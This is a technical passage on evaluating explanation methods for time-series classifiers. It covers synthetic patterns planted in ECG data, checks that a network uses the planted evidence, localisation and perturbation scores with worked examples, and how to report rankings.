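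Another approach, which Nguyen and colleagues present in *Robust explainer recommendation* (2024), is AMEE, which scores explanations with several reference classifiers. If removing the highlighted parts makes all of them less accurate, the result is unlikely to be a quirk of one network. AMEE is therefore useful for finding which parts of a dataset carry information about the label, but less suitable for judging whether a map describes one particular network. A correct map of the one-lead ECG network could score badly if the reference classifiers use other leads, for much the same reason that ROAR can penalise a correct explanation after retraining.

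### Planting a pattern in a real recording

A dataset's maker can combine a real background with a known mask by adding the evidence to the recording. The motif datasets of Huang and colleagues add short patterns to a synthetic wave, and a similar procedure works on recorded heartbeats. The MIT-BIH windows are convenient for an example:

1. Keep only the windows with normal beats.
2. Within each person's windows, assign three new labels at random, in equal numbers.
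3. In the first class, add a small triangle that rises over 8 steps and falls over 22, at a random position. In the second, add its mirror image. Leave the third class unchanged.
4. Store the original window, the altered window and a mask over the 30 steps.

Random labels keep unplanned cues from helping a classifier. Recognising a person or a machine, for example, doesn't help, because each one's windows are divided equally among the classes. This only works if the dataset's maker discards the original labels. If the triangles were added only to recordings of patients with a block, a classifier could use either the triangle or the disease, but the mask would cover only the triangle.

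On independent noise, the mirrored triangles would rule out order-free cues, as the reversed ramps did earlier. But a heartbeat is not symmetrical in time. The mean still has the same distribution in both classes, but the variance and the maximum may differ slightly, depending on how each triangle overlaps with the heartbeat's waves. These two classes therefore still need the first two leakage checks. The untouched class needs a separate comparison, since any triangle raises the mean. The third check is also necessary, in case filtering or rescaling after step 3 has carried information into the background.

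Real recordings need some further checks of their own:

- **Edges.** The triangles start and end at zero for a reason. Suppose a ramp ended at 0.2 millivolts in a stretch where the noise is about 0.02. The drop back to the original curve would be ten times the noise, and two time steps would be enough to recognise the class. In white noise such an edge may go unnoticed, but in a smooth recording it stands out. The maker can train a classifier on just the few steps around each end of the pattern to see how much they reveal.
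- **Look-alikes.** The T wave of a normal heartbeat typically rises slowly and falls faster, much like the mirrored triangle. If the classifier responds to T waves, a correct explanation highlights them and loses points. Running the classifier on the original windows shows how often it mistakes a natural wave for a planted one.
- **Related channels.** In a twelve-lead ECG, adding a pattern f to lead III alone would break the rule that lead III equals lead II minus lead I. A classifier could then calculate III − II + I, which is exactly f with the heartbeat removed. Leads I and II would be perfect suppressors, and a correct explanation would highlight both outside the mask.

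To avoid the last problem, the maker can add f to lead II and recalculate the leads that depend on it. Leads III and aVF then also gain f, while aVR and aVL gain −f/2, and the mask has to cover all five. Planting the pattern in a chest lead is simpler, because no other lead is calculated from it. But neighbouring chest leads record much of the same heartbeat, so a classifier can still use them to estimate the background and subtract it.

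This design has an advantage over both annotated recordings and archives because it stores the original values. Restoring them at the 30 altered steps completely removes the planted evidence and leaves a real recording, of a kind the classifier was trained on in the third class. An expert cannot remove a bundle branch block from an annotated recording in this way.

A good localisation score on real heartbeats with planted triangles shows that the explanation method can find a small event amid drift, noise and correlated channels. But the classifier has learned to recognise triangles, while a diagnostic network may combine much subtler signs from several parts of the beat. Planting something closer to a real symptom, such as a slightly widened QRS complex, can make the test more realistic, but widening the complex also shifts the rest of the beat or overwrites part of it. The ground-truth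 mask would then have to include every time step that the change affects.

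## Checking that the model uses the planted evidence

A ground-truth mask depends only on the series, whether the pattern sits on real heartbeats or on artificial noise. If two networks classify the same series correctly using different evidence, researchers still score both networks' explanations against the same mask. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, object that the same explanation then scores best whatever the model does. Their principle of model relativism requires that the best-scoring explanation can change when the model changes. A fixed mask doesn't allow this, so an explanation loses points for correctly showing that a network uses only half of the planted evidence or relies on a shortcut.

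*Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth* (2019) had already argued that, strictly speaking, nobody can annotate the true explanation of a deep network. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) applies the objection to groups of models that make similar predictions but may work differently inside. Explanations would be most useful there because accuracy cannot separate such models, but a fixed mask gives higher scores to explanations that hide the differences.

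The 2025 example from Rawal and colleagues is less convincing. It uses a linear model with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Several common scores compare only the order and signs of the attributions with those of the weights, so they would not change if the weights were 0.99 and 0.01. This shows that order and sign describe a model only coarsely, but the reference in the example does at least come from the model, whereas a planted mask contains no information about it.

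Baer cites this criticism and gives the usual reply that high accuracy suggests the model relies on the pattern. The accuracy needed for this depends on the task, and one can calculate it for the two-frequency dataset of Turbé and colleagues.

### What accuracy proves in the two-frequency task

The label in that dataset is 1 if the frequencies of two bursts, both whole numbers of hertz from 10 to 50, add up to at least 60. Suppose a network reads only one burst and measures 22 hertz. The label is 1 only if the other burst's frequency is at least 38 hertz, which is true of 13 of the 41 possible frequencies, so the network should answer 0. In general, its best rule is to answer 1 if the frequency it reads is at least 30 hertz. This rule is right for 1,261 of the 1,681 possible pairs of frequencies, or 75.0%. An accuracy of 75% is therefore no evidence that a network uses both bursts.

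Accuracy above 75% shows that the network uses both bursts in some way, but not that both matter in each series. For example, a network that checks only whether any burst reaches 37 hertz would be right for 1,408 pairs, or 83.8%. In a series with bursts of 45 and 20 hertz, the slower burst would not affect this network's answer, so a correct explanation would leave it out. 83.8% is therefore a safer threshold than 75%.

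The three networks of Turbé and colleagues reached accuracies between 92.9% and 95.8%, so they must combine the two frequencies in many series, but not necessarily in all. A network could use only the burst on the lower-numbered channel when its frequency is at most 17 or at least 43 hertz, and otherwise use both bursts and add their frequencies correctly. It would be right 96.2% of the time, slightly more often than the best of the three real networks, but would use only one burst in 39% of the series.

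The two-ramp design suggested earlier is much stricter, because the direction of one ramp does not help predict whether the two directions agree. A network that used only one ramp in 39% of the series would get half of those wrong, so its accuracy could not exceed about 80%. Anyone relying on the accuracy argument should choose a task like this one.

### Series in which one burst decides the label

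If one burst is at 50 hertz, the label is always 1, because the other is at least 10 hertz. A network may have learned this, and a correct map would then highlight only the 50-hertz burst. The mask marks both bursts, so the map would miss 100 of the 200 marked cells. If all other cells tie and the scoring breaks ties at random, the area under the precision-recall curve would be about 0.57, even though the map is correct.

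These series make up only 4.8% of the possible pairs, so they hardly affect an average over the whole dataset. They matter more when someone inspects single series, for example to find where an explanation method fails, because the lowest scores may then come from the easiest series. The average is affected more by cases in which a network happens to stop after one burst. With the imagined network above, perfectly correct maps would average about 0.83.

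If the code leaves out 50 when it draws the frequencies, the best accuracy from one burst is still 75%, but a 10-hertz burst, instead of a 50-hertz one, decides the label by itself, and that label is always 0. Either way, the dataset's maker can drop the affected series before scoring or mark only the burst that decides the label.

Marking only the deciding burst assumes that a burst matters only if replacing it with one of a different frequency can change the label. Replacing the other burst this way never does. Deleting it, however, leaves a single burst of 50 hertz. A network that adds up frequencies then gets 50, which is below 60, and outputs 0, so the other burst looks essential by that test. Replacement is the better test here because every series in the training data had two bursts.

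### Checks to run before scoring

The checks below test the network whose explanations will be scored, whereas the leakage checks described earlier train new classifiers to test the dataset. The network checks are easiest with synthetic data, because the dataset's maker has stored the background and the planted pattern separately.

1. Calculate the best accuracy that a model can reach with only part of the evidence. Require the network to exceed it clearly on held-out series.
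2. Replace the evidence with background. Accuracy should fall to chance.
3. Replace the background and keep the evidence. The individual predictions should stay the same.
4. Exchange the evidence between series of different classes. The predictions should follow the evidence.
5. Train several networks of each architecture with different random seeds, and repeat the checks on every one.

The accuracy threshold covers only the partial strategies that somebody has thought of. Someone who stopped at the one-burst calculation would miss the strategy that reaches 83.8%. The test set also has to be large enough. With 1,000 series, an accuracy of 84% has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, so a result of 85% would not be clearly above the threshold.

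When the evidence is removed, a network will often give the same answer for every series. Its accuracy in the two-frequency task would then be 51.2% or 48.8%, depending on the answer. Accuracy well above that proves that the network uses information from outside the mask. A drop to chance proves less, because a network can depend on the evidence only indirectly. In the bump dataset, for example, a network that only computes the average of the series also drops to chance when the bump is removed, because the bump is what raised the average.

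Researchers can replace the background in two ways, and it is worth doing both because they reveal different faults. In the suppressor example, the model subtracts a channel that records only a disturbance from one that records the signal and the same disturbance. If the researcher draws a new disturbance and uses it in both channels, the model is still always right, which rules out a leak from the background but does not detect the suppressor. If the researcher draws a new disturbance only for the channel outside the mask, accuracy falls to about 70%, which shows that the model depends on that channel.

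Accuracy alone isn't enough, because it stays the same if as many predictions become correct as become wrong. The researcher should also count the individual predictions that change. A few changes are normal in series close to the decision threshold, such as those whose frequencies add up to 59 or 60.

Exchanging evidence produces a series that the generator could have made, so the network's input isn't unfamiliar. In the two-frequency task, exchanging one burst at a time is more informative. If a series has bursts of 22 and 41 hertz, the researcher can keep the 22-hertz burst and replace the other with each possible frequency in turn. The prediction should switch from 0 to 1 between 37 and 38 hertz. If it never switches, the network ignores the replaced burst in this series. This test detects the network that passes the accuracy threshold but uses only one burst in 39% of the series. It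 doesn't show which part of a burst the network uses, though exchanging half a burst at a time would narrow that down.

The network that averages each series in the bump dataset passes all of these interventions. Removing the bump lowers the average, fresh noise hardly changes it, and moving the bump to another series raises the average there. To detect such a network, the researcher has to change the average without adding the bump's shape. The bump adds 1.5 to each of 30 steps, a total of 45. Adding 0.45 to all 100 steps of a series without a bump raises its total by the same amount. A network that computes the average will classify this series as containing a bump, while one that recognises the shape should not.

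Repeating the checks for each network is necessary because one network's results are a poor guide to another's. Rawal and colleagues (2026) stress that models with nearly the same predictions can rely on different inputs. If localisation scores differ widely between seeds while accuracy stays the same, the networks probably use different parts of the evidence, and the mask fits some of them better than others. Networks that all behave alike may still share a shortcut, since they learned from the same data. Researchers should also report how many networks failed the checks, because leaving them out without comment would restrict the test to networks that happen to suit the mask.

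### An answer key computed from the model

Instead of checking that the network fits the mask, a researcher can derive the answer key from the network. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues do this in a framework for images, tables and time series. They divide the input into meaningful components, remove one at a time, and define its importance as

g = f(x) − f(x without the component),

where f is the model's output. If removing a component lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.3, its importance is 0.6. The key remains correct if the model uses a shortcut, as long as the shortcut lies in one of the components.

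Their time series come from pictures. FunnyBirds is an existing set of artificial bird images made up of a beak, eyes, feet, a tail, wings and a body, and each class has its own combination of shapes and colours. The steps for one series are as follows:

1. Reduce the picture to a black-and-white silhouette. Some classes differ only in colour, so 47 of the original 50 remain.
2. Trace the outline and record each point's distance from the centre of the bird. This gives one channel with up to 1,251 steps.
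3. Remove a part, such as the tail, from the picture. Trace the outline again and measure the distances from the original centre.
4. Run the classifier on both series. The difference in output is the importance of the part, and every step that belongs to the part gets the same value.

Removing the part from the picture avoids having to choose replacement values for a stretch of the series, but it also changes the length of the outline. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues write that the fixed centre keeps each time step at the same place on the bird. It keeps the distances comparable, but if the outline becomes shorter, all the steps after the missing tail move forward. This shift, rather than the loss of the tail, could cause part of the change in output.

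The classifier, MultiRocket, summarises the series with many random filters and passes the results to a linear model. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.63. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that the low score doesn't matter, because the key describes what the model does, not what it should do. They are right, and this is an advantage over a planted mask, which is of little use with a weak model. However, explanation methods may not rank the same way on a better classifier.

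The table shows two of their scores. Similarity takes the smaller of the map's and the key's importance values at each step and adds these up, giving 1 if the map and key are identical. The other score measures how well the map ranks important steps above randomly chosen ones, where 0.5 is chance level. RISE repeatedly hides random parts of the series and assigns each step the model's average output over the versions where that step was visible. T-SHAP, which has two variants, computes Shapley values for stretches of the series.

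| Method | Similarity | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.522 | 0.709 |
| LIME | 0.442 | 0.646 |
| T-SHAP, sliding windows | 0.424 | 0.490 |
| T-SHAP, regions of interest | 0.386 | 0.490 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.007 | 0.500 |

None of the methods closely matches the key. The similarity scores are also hard to judge without a control. If the key spread its importance evenly over half of the steps, a map that gave every step equal importance would score 0.5, almost as high as RISE. KernelSHAP treated every time step as a separate input, and its poor result is consistent with earlier poor results on long series.

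### Does the key favour methods that work the same way?

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude from RISE's lead that methods which hide parts of the input are particularly well suited to time series. However, the key also comes from removing parts, which may give RISE an advantage. RISE's coarse, smooth masks also suit a key in which whole stretches have the same value. The series experiment cannot settle whether hiding parts of the input works better for time series, because all the methods in it alter the input and none uses gradients.

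Their experiment with tabular data gives a clearer answer. Each of three inputs has 101 possible levels between 0 and 1, and an input's importance is the change in output when it drops by one level. This is almost exactly how one estimates a gradient numerically. As expected, the gradient method reached a similarity of 0.980, while Integrated Gradients reached 0.642 and KernelSHAP 0.601.

The lower scores don't mean that those methods were wrong. The label in this experiment depends on whether

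0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2)

exceeds 0.6. Take x₁ = 0.95 and x₂ = 0.4. The first sine is almost at its peak, so a small change in x₁ has little effect, and by the key x₂ is about five times as important. Compared with a baseline of zero, though, x₁ contributes 0.50 to the sum and x₂ only 0.15. A method that explains the difference from zero should rank x₁ far ahead, and it loses points here for doing so.

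Rawal and colleagues show that this is a general problem with scores based on altering the input. Such a score typically measures how well the attributions predict the model's output on altered inputs. One can always define an explanation method that chooses its attributions to maximize that score, and this method will rank first. With random Gaussian alterations and squared errors, the method is LIME. It becomes the gradient as the alterations become very small, and SHAP with a suitable choice of which inputs to hide.

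This advantage doesn't always appear. For the silhouettes before their conversion into series, the key also came from removing whole parts, but RISE's similarity was 0.343, compared with 0.378 to 0.380 for the three gradient-based methods. An explanation method can also only partly imitate how the key was made, because it isn't given the boundaries between the planted components.

Rawal and colleagues propose a score, AXE, that does not alter inputs. It takes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and finds the data points whose values on those inputs are closest to those of the point being explained. If the model gives these neighbours the same prediction as that point, the explanation gets a high score. The researchers tested AXE on models that base their decisions on race or sex but behave harmlessly on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generate. In all ten comparisons, AXE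 scored the true explanation above the false ones. A score that alters the most important input failed in three of the ten, and one that alters the unimportant inputs failed in seven.

These were tables with fixed columns, and each model used a single input. AXE would be hard to apply when the evidence changes position from one series to the next. In the two-frequency data, only one series in 15 has its bursts on the same two channels as a given series, and each burst can start at any of 401 positions. Comparing two series at the same cells would therefore mostly compare a burst with background. AXE also measures whether inputs predict the model's output, not whether the model uses them. If two ECG leads carry the same information, AXE cannot show which one the network uses.

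For planted data, replacing components with others from the same generator is more practical. For example, a network might correctly add the frequencies in a series with bursts of 22 and 41 hertz. If the 41-hertz burst gets a random new frequency, the sum stays at 60 or more in 13 of 41 cases. The average output for class 1 therefore falls from 1 to 0.32, which gives the burst an importance of 0.68. The same calculation gives 0.22 for the 22-hertz burst. When one burst is at 50 hertz, the importance of the other is exactly zero, as it should be. The researcher can also treat the square waves as components, so that the key includes them for any network that uses them.

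Replacing one component at a time still fails when the evidence is redundant. In the earlier example with two identical bumps, this method gives both an importance of zero, while Shapley values give each 1/2. With few components, a researcher can compute both answer keys, one from single replacements and one from Shapley values. Six components can be present or absent in only 64 combinations, so exact Shapley values take 64 runs of the network per series. If an explanation method does well against both keys, its good score doesn't depend on the choice between them. Where the keys disagree, the ranking depends on the definition of importance, so the researcher has to say which definition the explanation is supposed to meet.

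## Scoring explanations and reading a ranking

A network that passes these checks probably uses the planted evidence. Researchers then need a formula to score each explanation map. Several formulas are in use, and they can rank the same two maps in opposite orders.

### The localisation scores

Suppose a series has N cells, the mask marks P of them, and the map gives cell i the attribution aᵢ. Two simple scores come from an image benchmark, *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020). Relevance mass accuracy is the share of all attribution that lies inside the mask:

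mass = (sum of aᵢ over the marked cells) / (sum of aᵢ over all cells).

Relevance rank accuracy looks only at the P cells with the highest attributions:

rank = (number of marked cells among the top P) / P.

The pointing game, usually credited to *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), checks only the cell with the highest attribution. The explanation scores a hit if that cell is marked and a miss if not.

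Two other scores use the whole ranking. Going down the ranking from the top, one can calculate after each cell the precision (the share of the selected cells that are marked) and the recall (the share of the marked cells that are selected). The area under the curve of precision against recall is the AUPRC of earlier sections. A common way to calculate it is average precision:

AP = (1/P) × (sum, over the marked cells, of the precision at that cell's rank).

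The ROC curve plots recall against the share of unmarked cells selected. The area under it is the probability that a marked cell outranks an unmarked one:

ROC area = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / (P × (N − P)).

The separate precision and recall areas, AUP and AUR, use the size of the attributions instead of their rank. Liu and colleagues, who follow the Dynamask paper here, select every cell whose attribution is at least τ, and let τ run from 0 to 1:

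AUP = ∫ precision(τ) dτ,  AUR = ∫ recall(τ) dτ.

This requires attributions between 0 and 1, so for most methods someone has to rescale them first.

In this example, a single channel has ten steps, and the mask marks steps 4 and 5. Map A gives the first five steps attributions of 0.05, 0.05, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.10, and each of the last five 0.02, for a total of 1. The marked steps hold 0.40 + 0.10, so the mass is 0.50. The top two steps are 4 and 3, and only step 4 is marked, so the rank accuracy is also 0.50. Step 4 has the highest attribution and is marked, so the map scores a hit. The marked steps rank first and third, where the precision is 1 and 2/3, so the average precision is 0.83. There are 16 pairs of a marked and an unmarked step, and only one is in the wrong order, with unmarked step 3 ranked above marked step 5, so the ROC area is 15/16, or 0.94.

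Map B gives 0.29 to step 9, 0.26 to step 4, 0.24 to step 5 and 0.03 to each of the other seven steps. In the table, p is P/N, the share of marked cells. For AUP and AUR, the highest attribution in each map is scaled to 1.

| Score | Map A | Map B | Random map, long series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | p |
| Rank accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | p |
| Pointing game | Hit | Miss | Hit with probability p |
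| Average precision | 0.83 | 0.58 | p |
| ROC area | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| AUP | 0.62 | 0.54 | p |
| AUR | 0.63 | 0.86 | Average scaled attribution |

Mass accuracy and rank accuracy don't distinguish the two maps. Map A scores much higher on average precision, because an error at the top of the ranking lowers the precision at every marked cell below it. Map B scores higher on AUR, which is the average scaled attribution of the marked cells, because it gives both cells nearly the maximum.

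An explanation can have perfect rank accuracy but low mass accuracy. If a mask covers 5% of the cells and each marked cell has five times the attribution of each unmarked one, the rank accuracy is 1 but the mass accuracy is 0.21. Höllig and colleagues found lower mass accuracy than rank accuracy on average in XTSC-Bench, and concluded that the methods found relevant cells but gave them little of the total attribution. Mass accuracy also depends on the scale of the attributions. Squaring all of map A's values raises its mass accuracy from 0.50 to 0.64 without changing the ranking.

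The ROC area can be high even when the top of the map is wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 cells are marked, and 20 unmarked cells rank above all of them. None of the 20 brightest cells is marked, so the rank accuracy is 0. The ROC area is still 0.98, because the marked cells outrank the other 960 unmarked cells. Average precision is 0.32, which describes such a map better.

None of these scores accounts for an error's distance from the mask. Map A's main error is the 0.30 at step 3, next to the evidence. If that value swapped places with the 0.02 at step 10, every score in the table would stay the same, even though the error would be five steps from the mask. In a long recording, a near miss may still direct an engineer to the right place. A simple remedy is to calculate the score a second time without the steps that border the mask. Leaving out steps 3 and 6 raises map A's average precision to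 1, but it would not help if the error were at step 10.

### Negative attributions and ties

The formulas above assume that a higher attribution means more importance, but many methods also produce negative values. Suppose map A gave step 5 an attribution of −0.10 instead of 0.10. There are three ways to handle this:

| Treatment | Mass accuracy | Average precision | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the sign | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
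| Set negative values to zero | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Take absolute values | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.94 |

Absolute values usually suit a planted mask best, because the mask marks where the evidence is, not which class it favours. A correct map can give planted evidence negative values, as with the slow burst in the two-frequency dataset. Plain gradients may also change sign every half cycle within a single sine wave, because a negative gradient only means that the output would rise if the value fell. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* keeps only the positive values, which makes sense if the question is what supported the prediction.

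Mass accuracy should not exceed 1, but it can if attributions keep their signs. For example, if the attributions sum to 0.5 inside the mask and −0.4 outside, the formula gives 0.5/(0.5 − 0.4) = 5. Signs have to be handled the same way for every method in a comparison, and the paper has to state how.

Ties also cause arbitrary differences. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* describes a penalty that sorts Dynamask's attributions and pulls them towards a row of zeros followed by ones. This makes the map easier to read but leaves large groups of cells with almost the same value. If all values are exactly 0 or 1, AUP and AUR are the precision and recall of the selected cells.

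Joining the points of a precision-recall curve with straight lines can inflate the area under it, as happened for Dynamask on the State dataset. Suppose 15 of 600 cells are marked, and a map gives 1 to a single marked cell and 0 to all the others. Precision is 1 at a recall of 1/15 and 0.025 at a recall of 1. A straight line between these two points gives an area of 0.545, while average precision gives 0.09.

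Leung and colleagues, in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Predictions*, found a similar problem with the mean rank. If 100 cells tie for first place, one convention gives them all rank 1 and another gives them all their average rank, 50.5. Dynamask did much worse under the second convention. It is safer to use average precision and to give tied cells their average rank.

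### Correcting for the size of the mask

A random map orders the cells independently of the mask, so on average a share p of the top-ranked cells is marked, however many are selected. Precision is therefore about p at every level of recall, and the area under the precision-recall curve is also about p.

To compare datasets, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, rescale the area:

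corrected AUPRC = (AUPRC − p) / (1 − p).

With this correction, a random map scores 0, a perfect map scores 1, and a map worse than random gets a negative score. An AUPRC of 0.50 becomes 0.38 if the mask covers 20% of the cells, and 0.17 if it covers 40%. The correction can change which of two scores is higher. TimeX's published scores are 0.71 on SeqComb-UV and 0.69 on SeqComb-MV, but they become 0.66 and 0.68 after correcting for masks that cover about 15% and 4% of the cells.

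If the share of marked cells, p, varies between series, each series' score needs to be corrected before averaging. The same formula works for mass and rank accuracy, at least when attributions are non-negative. The ROC area needs no adjustment because a random map scores 0.50 whatever the value of p.

In short series, the average precision of a random map is somewhat higher than p, the fraction of cells that are marked, because a single marked cell ranked near the top by chance raises the score a lot. With two marked steps out of ten, p is 0.20 but a random map averages 0.37. With 30 out of 150, p is also 0.20 and the average is 0.22. Scoring a few hundred random maps with the same code gives the right value for any length and any formula.

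The correction removes only the effect of chance, but larger targets can also be easier for some methods. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, restricting the test to targets of more than 1,000 pixels raised the rank accuracy of Integrated Gradients from 0.53 to 0.65, but that of layer-wise relevance propagation only from 0.72 to 0.73. Chance would not explain this difference, because it would have affected both methods alike.

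### One class can carry the whole score

Perturbation tests need no mask, but they have a related problem with averages. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, an earlier study by the same group, tested five explanation methods on four UCR datasets with two convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime. It uses the degradation score. Let Mᵢ be the predicted probability after replacing the i highest-ranked portions of the series, and Lᵢ the probability after replacing the i lowest-ranked ones. The score is the average of Lᵢ − Mᵢ over all steps. It is positive if the highest-ranked portions matter more to the prediction than the lowest-ranked ones, about 0 if the order makes no difference, and negative if the lowest-ranked portions matter more.

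The study replaced up to half of each series, 2% at a time, using six kinds of replacement values and then nine constants between −2 and 2. It also introduced a class-adjusted score, which subtracts half the difference between the two classes' scores from the average score. If one class scores 1 and the other 0, the average is 0.5 and the adjusted score is 0. When the two classes are the same size, the adjusted score equals the score of the worse class.

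On FordA, occlusion with zeros as replacement values averaged 0.205 across the two classes for InceptionTime, one of the best results for that dataset. The adjusted score was −0.001, so one class must have scored about 0.41 and the other about zero. None of the nine replacement constants fixed this imbalance, and the best adjusted score for any method on FordA was 0.010.

This probably happens because the network associates the replacement values with one of the classes. If the network classifies a flat line as class 0, flattening any part of a class 0 series leaves the prediction unchanged. A correct map and a random map both score about 0 on that class, so the test cannot distinguish them. Class 0 is then the default class from the discussion of evidence by absence, and the study similarly recommends reporting each class separately and trying replacement values that push predictions towards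 different classes.

### When mask scores and perturbation tests disagree

On recordings without a mask, nobody can tell whether the maps for the unresponsive class are really worse. Baer and colleagues therefore built eight synthetic datasets, each with 1,000 training, 300 validation and 300 test series of 150 steps. Every series is standard Gaussian noise plus one pattern (a level shift, pulse, sine wave or rising trend) at a random position. In four datasets the classes differ in the pattern's amplitude (1 or 2, with length fixed at 60 steps), and in the other four they differ in its length (30 or 60 steps, with amplitude fixed at 2). Class 1 has the stronger or longer pattern.

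The team trained both kinds of network and applied the gradient, Integrated Gradients and occlusion. They scored each map against the mask with the corrected AUPRC. They also calculated degradation scores by replacing as many steps as the pattern covers, either with zeros or with new Gaussian noise.

The two kinds of score favoured opposite classes on most datasets. Maps for class 1 matched the mask better on seven of the eight datasets. For example, occlusion on the ResNet scored 0.681 for sine waves of amplitude 2 and 0.308 for those of amplitude 1. Maps for class 0 did better in the perturbation test on six datasets. The rank correlation between the two scores, calculated for each dataset and class, ranged from −0.18 to 0.291. Choosing between two maps by the perturbation test would often mean choosing the one that fits the mask less well.

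Baer and colleagues conclude that a perturbation test does not reliably show whether a map has found the planted pattern. Their results support this but don't show that the perturbation test is at fault, because the mask may be a poor description of what these networks use. In the length datasets, a 30-step sine wave matches the first half of a 60-step one, apart from the noise. The short wave differs only in ending sooner, and the steps after its end lie outside the mask. A correct map for class 0, the short wave, could highlight those steps and lose points, and maps for class 0 did score lower on this dataset.

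The datasets may also contain the leak through rescaling. If the team standardised each series separately, as their description suggests, the background drops to about −0.31 next to a 30-step level shift and to about −0.57 next to a 60-step one. A network could then use the background alone to tell the classes apart. Accuracy above 90% doesn't rule this out, and InceptionTime reached only 72% on the pulses with different amplitudes. Baer and colleagues say that a network may legitimately use sparse markers such as change points, and they suspect this for the level shifts. Exchanging patterns and backgrounds between series, as described in the previous section, would show how far the mask can be trusted here.

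### The choice of replacement values

In *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*, Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025) tested how much a perturbation test depends on the values that replace the removed ones. They compared 23 kinds of replacement on five UCR datasets, using 12 ways of ranking the time steps, one of them random, and five network architectures with five trained networks each.

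Their measure has two parts. The first is a degradation score that gives most weight to the earliest replacements. The weights fall with the cube of the share not yet replaced, so a difference halfway through counts about an eighth as much as one at the start. The second part is the share of series with a positive score minus the share with a negative one. If 80% are positive and 20% negative, this part is 0.60. The final index is the harmonic mean of the two parts, so 0.30 and 0.60 give 0.40.

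The index ignores the sign when both parts are negative, because a map that consistently scores important steps below unimportant ones still separates the two. Checking the signs before choosing a method helps avoid one whose maps need to be inverted.

No replacement was best for every dataset and network. For the ResNet, linear interpolation across the gap worked best on FordA, with an index of 0.45. On one of two fetal ECG datasets, copying the neighbouring stretch from the left reached 0.81. On that ECG dataset, zeros were among the best choices for InceptionTime. The two networks had similar accuracy, so Šimić and colleagues conclude that the right replacement depends on what the network has learned as well as on the data. This is also a reason to doubt that a generative model trained on the recordings would solve the problem.

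The recommended default replacements are zeros, the average of the series, and the output of a Laplace filter, which replaces each value with a measure of how sharply the curve bends there. Smoothing the curve is not recommended; on average it did no better than deliberately unrealistic values 100 times the largest in the series. Uniform noise, XTSC-Bench's default for real recordings, had an index of about 0.23 on FordA with a ResNet, roughly half that of the best replacements.

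Several replacements are better than one, but their results have to be combined. *Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification* uses four: constants or Gaussian noise, each based on either the individual time step or the whole dataset. Šimić and colleagues rank the explanation methods once per replacement and average the ranks, weighting each replacement by the square of the best index any method achieved with it. This keeps useless replacements from affecting the result.

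### Averages and single series

A doctor looks at the explanation for one patient, so the average over a test set is only part of what matters. Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo illustrate this in *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* with DeepSHAP on a synthetic dataset. When they replaced the top 15% of cells, the network's score fell by 66% on average. It fell steeply in some series, where the highlighted cells clustered on the decisive wave, but hardly at all in others, where they were scattered over the whole series.

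An average drop of 0.66 can mean that a method causes a drop of 0.66 in every series, or a drop of 0.95 in 70% of series and none in the rest. To tell such cases apart, the paper plots the distribution of drops and measures its skewness and kurtosis. Skewness is negative if most series have a large drop and a few have a much smaller one. High kurtosis means that most values are close together, with a few outliers.

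The team applied this to six methods on the synthetic dataset and 20 public ones. DeepSHAP was the most consistent for convolutional networks, and Shapley Value Sampling was the most consistent for the Bi-LSTM and the transformer. These methods also had the best averages, so consistency and average quality usually go together. But for the transformer on the synthetic data, Shapley Value Sampling and DeepLIFT came close to DeepSHAP on average and were much less consistent.

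Kurtosis alone is misleading because it describes the shape of the distribution, not how large the drops are. In a test with added noise, KernelSHAP had a high kurtosis because it was useless on nearly every series, with drops close to zero. Wei and colleagues recommend looking at consistency only for methods with a good average drop. The share of series with a drop below, say, 0.1 would be easier to understand and would avoid this problem.

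A small drop also doesn't prove that the map is wrong. A series far from the decision threshold can lose much of its evidence before the prediction changes. To check this, the team trained a transformer with better-calibrated probabilities. The methods became more consistent, but their ranking stayed the same. The distribution of drops could also have two peaks because one class doesn't respond to the replacement values. Plotting the drops separately for each class would show whether this is the cause.

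### What a ranking has to report

A ranking needs a random map scored with the same code as the real ones. On FordA, Šimić and colleagues' index for a ResNet was 0.009 for random attributions, 0.005 for KernelSHAP and 0 for LIME, so these two methods were useless at their default settings. Without the random map, the ranking would have shown only that they came last. An untrained network is a good second control because it has learned nothing to explain, and none of the methods scored above 0.006 on it. For mask scores, the table should also include the fixed map that rates each time step by how often it belongs to the evidence.

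The comparison also has to cover several architectures, and several networks of each architecture that differ only in random seed. With the Laplace filter on the Wafer dataset, Šimić and colleagues' best index for the ResNet averaged 0.46 over five networks, with a standard deviation of 0.16, so a single network could easily have given 0.30 or 0.60. Testing more series on the same network doesn't reduce this uncertainty, so the error range should be calculated from the differences between networks. *Signal or noise?*, a 2026 study of ECG classifiers, shows that a larger scale is feasible, having applied 12 methods to 90 convolutional networks and produced more than 1.5 million maps.

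The main table should show scores by class and the number of series in each class, because an average over a test set with 90% of one class is practically the score for that class. It should also show the spread across series, as a median and a lower percentile or as the share of failures. If two methods explain the same series, the difference between their scores on each series is more informative than two separate averages, because the same series are hard for both.

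Researchers have to choose each method's settings on series that play no part in the final score. Suppose someone tries 20 equally good settings, and each measured score has a random error of 0.02. The best of the 20 will look about 0.04 better than it is, which is enough to change the ranking in many published tables. Every method, including the old baselines, should be tried with the same number of settings.

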